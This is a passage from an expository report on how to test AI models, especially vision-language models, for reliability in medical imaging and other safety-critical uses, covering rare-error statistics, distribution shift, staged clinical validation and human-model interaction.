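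Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They found that accuracy had improved greatly over two years but reliability had improved only slightly. Reliability here combines consistency, robustness to small changes and the quality of the models' confidence. The tasks were not medical, so the result mainly shows that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy.

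Repetition can also make a model look more stable than it is. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on brain scans from 90 patients. Half had a glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from a cancer elsewhere. Tissue examination had confirmed every diagnosis. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 so that the same input would give nearly the same output each time.

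The researchers then changed parts of the input that should not affect the diagnosis. An MRI scan is a series of slices through the head, and reversing their order changed the models' answers for 6% to 49% of patients, depending on the model and the type of scan. Listing "metastasis" before "glioblastoma" in the prompt changed 6% to 68% of the answers. MedGemma-27B was by far the least stable. With one type of scan, swapping the labels changed more than half of its correct diagnoses to wrong or "unsure" answers.

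A few of these changes may be random, since commercial models' answers can vary slightly even at a temperature of 0. But a developer who only repeated the original question would have seen almost none of them. A developer learns more by varying the order of the slices and labels, and can then refer patients whose diagnosis changes. A model that ignores the scan can still pass this test, though, as LLaVA-Rad's consistent answers about chest X-rays showed.

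### Referral thresholds on a new task

Even if a model's accuracy on photographs does not carry over to medical scans, its confidence may still drop on the harder task, so that it refers more cases to a person. This would support transferring evaluation results only if the referral threshold also worked on scans, and a threshold that works on one task need not work on another.

Khoramfar and colleagues provide a good test because they showed the models two types of scan of the same patients. One used a contrast agent. The other, called T2, mainly shows water in the tissue, including the swelling around a tumour. They told the models to answer "unsure" if the images were ambiguous or insufficient. The table gives the share of "unsure" answers and the accuracy of the rest, which is calculated from the study's figures. Guessing would be right half the time.

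| Model | "Unsure", contrast | Accuracy when answering, contrast | "Unsure", T2 | Accuracy when answering, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 75% | 9% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3% | 62% | 29% | 64% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2% | 65% | 34% | 73% |

All four models abstained more often on the T2 scans. This was enough to keep the accuracy of Qwen's and MedGemma's answers from falling, but the error rate among GPT-5.4's answers rose from 25% to 43%, on the same patients and with the same instructions. Gemini's smaller decline could be chance in a group of 90. A hospital that had checked GPT-5.4's referrals only on contrast scans would have had no warning of this rise in errors. The T2 scans were informative enough to read, since simpler classifiers, working from tumours that experts had outlined, classified 78% or 79% of the T2 scans correctly.

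The models also gave diagnoses when they clearly should have abstained. The researchers removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. A neuroradiologist examined 30 of these reduced scans and answered "unsure" for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave a diagnosis for 59% of the patients with contrast scans and 22% of those with T2 scans. Explicitly advising GPT-5.4 to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced the share of patients it diagnosed from these reduced contrast scans from 27% to 20%.

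A developer can deal with part of this problem by resetting the threshold for each task. In the exam study, the researchers sorted each model's answers on seven exams into ten groups by confidence and measured each group's accuracy. They then used that accuracy as the probability that an answer with similar confidence on the eighth exam was right. An answer with 90% confidence might therefore count as only 45% likely to be right. This is reasonable when the new questions resemble the old ones. On the newest exam, which doctors sat after all four models had come out, average confidence was almost the same as before and accuracy was one to five points higher.

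Mammograms differ from holiday photographs in this respect, and a change in prevalence alone can make a calibrated score misleading. The developer therefore has to measure the accuracy of each confidence group on mammograms whose outcomes are known. The groups with the highest confidence need the closest checking, because the model would answer those cases without referring them to a person.

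## How many test cases it takes to show that errors are rare

Suppose a developer checks a model's answers on 100 of the mammograms it is most confident about and finds no errors. A model that errs on one such mammogram in 50 would still have a 13% chance of getting all 100 right, so this result doesn't show that errors are rarer than one in 50.

### The zero-error bound

If a model errs on each case with probability $p$, and its errors are independent of one another, it gets $n$ cases right in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

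$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a complication.

| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
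| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A model that reads 100 mammograms without error could thus still make 3,000 errors among 100,000 women. Murlidaran and Eckstein compared models with human describers on 200 scenes. Even if a model had described all of them perfectly, they could not have concluded that its error rate was below 1.5%.

The 95% means that a model whose true error rate is above the limit would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model is below the limit also depends on how good the developer had reason to think the model was before the test. The 5% applies to each attempt. If developers test 14 models that each err once in 10,000 cases, each on 30,000 fresh cases, there is an even chance that at least one of them makes no errors by luck.

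Requiring a test with no errors can also fail good models. A model that errs once in 20,000 cases has half the error rate that a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. The developer can instead plan a larger test that allows a few errors. If up to five are allowed, showing that the error rate is below the same limit takes about 105,000 cases, and this model's chance of passing rises to 57%.

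### Finding enough positive cases

A developer can measure how often a model misses cancer only by testing it on women who have cancer. To show a sensitivity above 99.9%, the developer needs about 3,000 of these women and no misses. If 0.5% of women have cancer, as in the earlier screening example, that means screening about 600,000 women. The 597,000 without cancer add no evidence about sensitivity, but someone still has to follow them long enough to confirm that they didn't have it.

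Even a test with no misses in 3,000 cancer cases gives little evidence about rare types of cancer. If only 30 of those cases are of a rare type, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate for that type is 9.5%.

Developers avoid most of this work by enriching the test set, which means including far more positive cases than would occur in use. In a few weeks, a hospital's archive might supply 3,000 mammograms from women with confirmed cancer. A company that makes gun detectors has to stage its positive cases, because real gunmen are too rare for it to collect 3,000 examples.

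Someone has to choose the cases in an enriched test set, so they may not represent the cases met in use. An archive of confirmed cancers lacks those nobody found, which may be the hardest to see. An actor with a replica pistol may hold it in plainer view than an attacker would. Positive cases are also more common in an enriched set than in use, so the share of flags that are correct in the test does not carry over.

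If the developer knows how the selection differs from real use, weighting can correct for it. Suppose small tumours make up 10% of the cancers in a screening programme but half of a test set of 3,000, and the model misses 30 of the 1,500 small tumours and 3 of the 1,500 large ones. The raw miss rate is 1.1%. The rate to expect in the programme is

$$0.1 \times 2\% + 0.9 \times 0.2\% = 0.38\%.$$

If small tumours actually make up 30% of cancers, the weighted miss rate is 0.74%. The weighting can't account for types of tumour that are absent from the archive, because the archive provides no miss rate for them.

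The same idea works better where the weights are known exactly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling responses from a deliberately unsafe model and weighting each by how likely the model under test is to produce it. These weights can be calculated because a language model assigns a probability to every response, whereas no one can calculate how likely a screening programme is to produce a particular mammogram. With 500 samples, the paper's method can estimate rates of harmful output of around 1 in 10,000.

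### Cases that are not independent

The bound assumes independent errors. If a test set contains ten images from each of 300 women, a model that misreads one image of a woman will probably misread others. A common approximation for the number of independent cases that $n$ such images are worth is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of images per woman and $\rho$ the correlation between errors on images of the same woman. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 3,000 images are worth about 545 cases, and the limit after a clean test rises from 0.1% to 0.55%.

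The problem is worse for video. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out its next planned movement. Successive decisions concern almost the same scene, so Salako and Muhammad regard independence as an approximation at best. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes 30,000 decisions in 50 minutes, but nobody would accept 50 uneventful minutes on the road as evidence of an error rate below 1 in 10,000.

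### Error rates too low to test

Some requirements are too strict for any test to verify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical computers in airliners cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

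For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, they derive the probability that it survives another $t$ hours:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

If a system has run for some time without failure, the odds are 50:50 that it will run for as long again without failing. An observer would therefore have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have 50% confidence that it will run for another billion.

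Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by asking how long it would take to see a single failure. For a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, the expected wait is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Other kinds of evidence provide limited help. If a company's development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system $n$ times out of $n$, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed again with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Running several programs and taking a vote helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent,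 two programs will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Even if they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failures. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than independence predicts. Two models that read the same mammogram could share errors because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are hard for everyone.

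This argument is weaker for reading images than for flying aircraft. A flight computer receives perhaps ten inputs a second and must handle all of them without failing. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. A model can likewise read stored mammograms much faster than patients arrive, so the number of women whose outcomes are known becomes the limit on testing.

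In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can show depends on how much evidence someone can gather, and that they had not set a fixed number for it. They add that once computers make enormous simulated tests practical, the doubt is instead about whether the software that runs the test and the rule that scores it are correct. Image classifiers are scored against labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect model will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 cases, ten times as many as a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce.

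### Starting from a justified belief

Developers usually have some opinion of a system's reliability before testing it, and prior evidence can shorten a test. Relying on that opinion is risky because, when a test finds no errors, the conclusion depends heavily on what the developer already believed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must practically believe the system meets that requirement before testing begins.

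Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger by asking the assessor for only as much belief as the evidence justifies, and then assuming the worst about everything else. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Their starting point is a 2016 calculation by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-error bound, showing that self-driving cars have a lower rate takes

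$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death.

Suppose an assessor has grounds to be 90% sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, but has no other beliefs about its safety. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 10% chance that the car is only just more dangerous than human drivers. The assessor then starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test has to roughly double the odds. Zhao and colleagues find that this takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

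The same calculation applies to mammograms. An assessor who is 90% sure that a model misses at most 1 cancer in 100,000 needs about 755 positive cases with no misses, instead of 3,000, to be 95% sure that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. An assessor who is 10% sure needs about 5,200.

For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a separate safety system could justify being 90% sure, if it is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. A vision-language model that reads mammograms has no obvious equivalent, so being 10% sure seems more realistic.

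In one of Salako and Muhammad's scenarios for this method, a single error permanently destroys an assessor's confidence, because the assessor allows for the possibility that a good system never makes errors of that type. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for misses and another for false alarms. Salako and Muhammad also show that records that don't separate misses from false alarms can support dangerously optimistic claims.

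Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend being "candid" rather than assuming the worst. They favour using all the available information and reporting the whole range of plausible rates, because a deliberately pessimistic figure can lead to bad decisions later. For example, a hospital that treated the 3% upper limit from 100 mammograms read without error as the model's actual error rate might reject a model that would have saved lives.

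### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without errors can still contain near misses that help predict how often errors will occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to forecast how often a language model will do something harmful, such as explaining how to make a poison gas. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, which may be tiny but is seldom zero.

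Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The natural logarithms of these chances are −6.9 and −4.6, so a tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm by a third. If that pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has at least about a 5% chance, and one in 100,000 at least about 13%. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in a test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

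That is useful for a warning but crude for a safety limit. The largest deployments in their experiments were 1,000 times the size of the test, and the queries came from the same source in both. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring the chance of an offensive first word, and found that it was too low for all eleven models. They prove that the forecast can be badly wrong whenever deployment includes a rare kind of input missing from the test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly found that estimates of a rare, costly behaviour varied substantially with the mix of prompts.

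To use the method on mammograms, a developer would record how far above the threshold the model scored each cancer and extrapolate from the lowest scores. This could reveal that a model which missed no tumours in the test had come close to missing several. It would not reveal whether the model would miss a type of tumour that never appeared in the test.

### What low-stakes cases are worth

Everyday images are plentiful, so it would help if they could count towards the 3,000 cases. Statisticians have a way to count them at a discount, the power prior. It raises the likelihood of the earlier results to a power $w$ between 0 and 1. For $m$ clean low-stakes cases, this gives

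$$\left[(1-p)^m\right]^w = (1-p)^{wm},$$

which is the likelihood of $wm$ clean cases from the safety-critical task itself. The table shows what 10,000 clean low-stakes cases add to 1,000 clean mammograms from women with cancer.

| Weight | Direct cases they stand for | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

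Every row uses the same data, so the elevenfold difference in the limit comes entirely from the weight. A developer who picks a weight of 0.1 because it sounds cautious has assumed that the results transfer, which the test was supposed to establish.

Error-free results can't determine the weight either. Ten thousand photographs without an error limit the error rate on photographs to 0.03%, and 1,000 mammograms without a miss limit the miss rate to 0.3%. A model that is equally good at both tasks could produce these results, and so could one that is ten times worse at mammograms. The weight has to be estimated from other models' error counts on both tasks, since a correlation between benchmark scores does not show how many errors to expect.

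Using a fixed weight also becomes less cautious as the amount of low-stakes data grows. At a weight of 0.1, a million error-free captions of everyday images would count as 100,000 correctly read mammograms and outweigh any realistic direct test. A developer who uses a power prior should therefore cap the number of mammograms that the everyday images can count as.

Zhao and colleagues' method can be used to calculate how much more testing a car needs in a new city. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, enough for the 95% claim there, and the company wants to make the same claim in City B. If the assessor is certain that the car is no more dangerous in B, the car needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles in B, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor's belief in the car's design applied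 only to A. At 80% certainty, driving more miles in A without a death eventually increases the miles needed in B, because that record could also mean that A is an easy city.

If the assessor is no more than 10% sure that B is as safe as A, the record in A guarantees nothing about B and has a weight of 0. That weight is probably right for applying a record on street photographs to mammograms, because an assessor would struggle to defend even 10% confidence that a model errs no more often on mammograms than on street scenes. A record on mammograms from another hospital with similar patients and scanners could justify a much higher weight.

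### 271 million driverless miles

Driving is a rare case in which a company has collected roughly the amount of evidence these formulas require. Kalra and Paddock expected test fleets to need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

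Without a death, that distance would put an upper limit on the death rate of about 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate of 2013. A single death would raise the distance required from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The record is therefore barely long enough to support any conclusion about deaths. It is easily long enough to detect a large difference in injuries, because human drivers covering the same distance would have been involved in crashes that injured about 209 people at the national rate for 2013.

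Waymo reports that over more than 220 million miles through March 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same areas, and in 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The company made this comparison itself, but it is more careful than a comparison with a national average. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched the human figures to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's driving.

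A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also provides some independent support. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026).

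The miles come from five areas: 92.1 million from Phoenix, 82.4 million from the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million from Los Angeles, 21.1 million from Austin and 8.6 million from Atlanta. None of these places has long, snowy winters. Atlanta's share is so small that even if it included no deaths, the true death rate there could be more than 30 times that of human drivers.

These totals do not show how many miles were on freeways. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page, with data through December 2025, compared the cars with human drivers on surface streets, which exclude freeways. The results are therefore strong evidence about city streets in a few warm places and much weaker evidence about freeways.

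Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 271.3 million miles had been on freeways. Driving those 13.6 million miles without a death would show only that the freeway death rate was below about 22 per 100 million miles, which is 20 times the national rate for all roads. Some situations, such as construction closures on freeways, are rarer still. If the cars had met 100 closures and handled every one correctly, their true error rate could still be as high as 3%, the same limit as for 100 clean mammograms. Crash statistics would also miss mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as driving into a closed lane without hitting anything.

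## Testing in the place of use

A hospital can test a model on thousands of mammograms and still draw the wrong conclusion if those mammograms differ from the ones its own scanners produce. This difference between test cases and cases in use is called a distribution shift. The fifth premise of the transfer argument, that the conditions of use match those of the test, amounts to assuming that no shift is large enough to matter.

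### Kinds of shift

Patients or scenes may differ from place to place. Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, offers hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

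The equipment may differ too, even in the file format a scanner uses to save images. Prevalence may also differ, which is why 95% of the classifier's flags in the screening example were correct in one setting and 8% in another. Finally, two places may label the same cases differently. One hospital may count a patient as having sepsis if the bill lists it, and another only if certain test results confirm it. A model's score can then change even though the model and the patients are the same.

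Several shifts often occur together. Epic's model also did worse where sepsis was more common. Patients there were often sicker in other ways, so correcting the scores for prevalence alone would probably not have been enough.

### Subgroups behind a good average

A shift can do a lot of damage when a model fails on a subgroup that was rare in the test but is common in use. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found such a subgroup in a well-known collection of chest X-rays. A model for detecting collapsed lungs had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, so the chest-tube shortcut described earlier is a real problem. The overall figure hid this difference because 80% of the collapsed-lung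 cases in the test set had a drain.

Suppose that such a model has a sensitivity of 95% with a drain and 60% without. In a test set like this one, its overall sensitivity is

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\%.$$

In an emergency department where only 10% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, it is 63.5%, even though the model performs exactly as well as before on patients with a drain and on patients without one.

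A milder example is a model that found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, missing about 12. It found only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures, so 6% of the cases accounted for about a third of the misses. Subtle fractures are also the ones a busy doctor is most likely to want help with.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list and label the subgroups in advance, but this misses any they didn't think of. A radiologist can look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how the problem with the drains was found. A program can use the model's internal numbers to sort the cases into clusters, then compare error rates. This worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, against 84% in the low-error one. It did not produce useful groups on X-rays of bones and joints.

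Hospitals commonly check error rates by age, sex and other recorded attributes. That is worth doing, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that some failures depend on properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains. Clustering may also miss these failures, because developers train networks to ignore variations in those properties.

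### Stages of evidence

Nobody can list every shift in advance, so evaluators can instead test the model where people will use it. This usually happens in stages, each exposing the model to more of the real setting.

| Stage | What happens | What a good result can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | The finished model runs on stored cases from a new place | That its score depended on the developer's own data |
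| Silent running | It runs on new cases as they arrive, but staff do not see its output | That it fails on live data |
| Use with people in charge | Staff see the output and make the decisions | That it is unworkable with the staff and equipment there |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which people get care that involves the model | That the people who got it did better only because they were healthier |
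| Monitoring | Someone keeps counting errors after release | That a large decline has gone unnoticed |

Many models never get past the early stages of testing. *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI for kidney failure, examined 83 studies at the stage of building and testing models. Of these, 26.5% included external validation, and none reported prospective clinical validation, which would follow new patients.

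### External validation

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and about 12% of those alerts were right.

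Much of the gap came from labelling. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model's prediction could therefore count as correct even if a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. But the lower figure is the relevant one for hospitals, because they buy a warning system to learn of sepsis before their doctors notice it.

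External validation can also favour a model. In the VALID study (*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, 2026), Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues gave ten models the records of inpatients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For 300 patients, panels of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis from the whole record. Three AI models then scored the ten models' diagnoses, and those the hospital's doctors had made on the wards, against the panel's. All ten models scored better on average than the ward doctors. Between 10% and 18% of the models' diagnoses scored low enough on safety to suggest a risk of major harm, compared with 22% of the ward diagnoses.

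Some of those apparent errors were probably the panels' mistakes. For the 20 cases where models and panels disagreed most, more senior doctors made new diagnoses, and nine of the ten models scored higher than the panels against them.

Other features of the study made the task easier than ward work. The researchers left out patients whose records lacked essential information or tests, and doctors had already decided which tests to order. The records also included radiologists' written reports, so the result is weak evidence about how well the models read scans by themselves. Two Claude models gave a diagnosis for only about 65% of the patients, mainly because they accepted at most 100 images at a time. The study left the missing answers out of the models' averages, but a hospital would have had to diagnose those patients another way.

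A model can do well on average across a hospital's patients and still fail on the hardest ones. In *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), doctors picked 32 real cases, each with a feature they expected to mislead a model, such as a second fracture that is easy to overlook. Seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, passed 21% of the evaluations, and all seven failed the same eleven cases. Because the doctors chose difficult cases, the 21% does not predict how the systems would perform in an ordinary clinic. The shared failures are more worrying, because a hospital might hope to catch one model's mistakes by asking another. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems picked the same wrong option.

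### Silent running

Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children built a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model's area under the curve was 0.90. When they ran it on new patients in late 2020, without showing the results to the clinical team, the area fell to 0.50 and the model flagged every kidney (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*).

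The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the area only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs first, the area rose to 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial, in which it reached 0.91.

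Testing on an archive of JPEGs could never have exposed this fault. The failure was too complete to overlook, but a fault that affected only one make of ultrasound machine might not have shown up in the average. Kwong and colleagues therefore checked the second trial's results by make of machine, sex and side of the body, and sensitivity stayed above 90% in each group. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because only 28 patients in that trial had an obstruction.

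Hospitals still run silent trials, in which staff don't see the software's output. An NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, began with one and used the results to choose the software's settings. But there is no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, as *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes, so two hospitals may use the term for quite different things. Silent trials also can't show what staff would do with the output.

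### Use with people in charge

Google developed a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The system required images of a certain quality, and clinics with limited resources could not always provide them.

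Rejecting a poor photograph is a form of abstention, and sensible in itself. It would rarely happen on a test set of good photographs, but in a clinic each rejection means someone else has to examine the patient. If a clinic photographs 100 people and the system rejects 20 of the images, the staff have to arrange 20 more examinations, even if most of those people have healthy eyes.

A larger study suggests that the system itself worked well in Thai conditions. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the national screening programme between 2018 and 2020 and measured an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. To protect patients, retina specialists checked every image, so the study did not test what happens without a specialist, which is where the system would save the most work. It was a cohort study, with no randomised comparison to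 show whether patients were better off.

### A randomised trial

The strongest evidence in medical imaging comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Each woman was randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

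| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that are found between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were the main outcome, and the trial was designed to show that AI did not raise their number by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial rules out a large increase but does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Although the trial included 106,000 women, there were only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it.

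Sensitivity clearly improved, but most of the additional cancers found with AI would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Based on the rates in the table, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Finding the additional cancers early may save lives, but some might never have done any harm. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that most of the additional cancers were harmless.

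AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload, by 44% in the interim results, as ecancer reported in January 2026. If radiologists using AI can read far fewer images and miss no more cancers, the programme benefits even without a further drop in interval cancers.

These results apply to one workflow in one country's screening programme. The trial used Transpara 1.7.0, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). This software is specialised for mammography, so the trial provides no evidence that a general vision-language model could replace it.

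### Monitoring after release

In 2022 Epic released a second sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) measured its performance over 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, starting when the systems switched it on. The model's scores run from 0 to 100, and the table shows the threshold at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

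| Health system | Area under the curve | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new model was better than the old one everywhere. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The area under the curve also depends on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.86 for the same model using each patient's highest score and 0.62 counting every score separately. Counting scores separately is closer to practice, because nurses and doctors see them one at a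 time, as they arrive.

A model monitored in use can change the data that people judge it by, a problem the earlier stages mostly avoid. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm could count as a success. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not risen after the switch, which makes a large distortion unlikely.

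Their data cover between two and about seventeen months at each site, too short a period to show how the model's performance changes as it ages. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models. Waymo's crash record is a rare example of large-scale monitoring.

### The person and the model together

The Swedish trial tested radiologists working with software, which is the right thing to test because a model's performance alone can be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some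 used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

When the models received the full description, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

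In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered 2.2 possible conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. When two people described nearly the same signs of a brain haemorrhage, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

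Tests without real users did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and how well they identified conditions in each scenario bore no relation to how well real people did.

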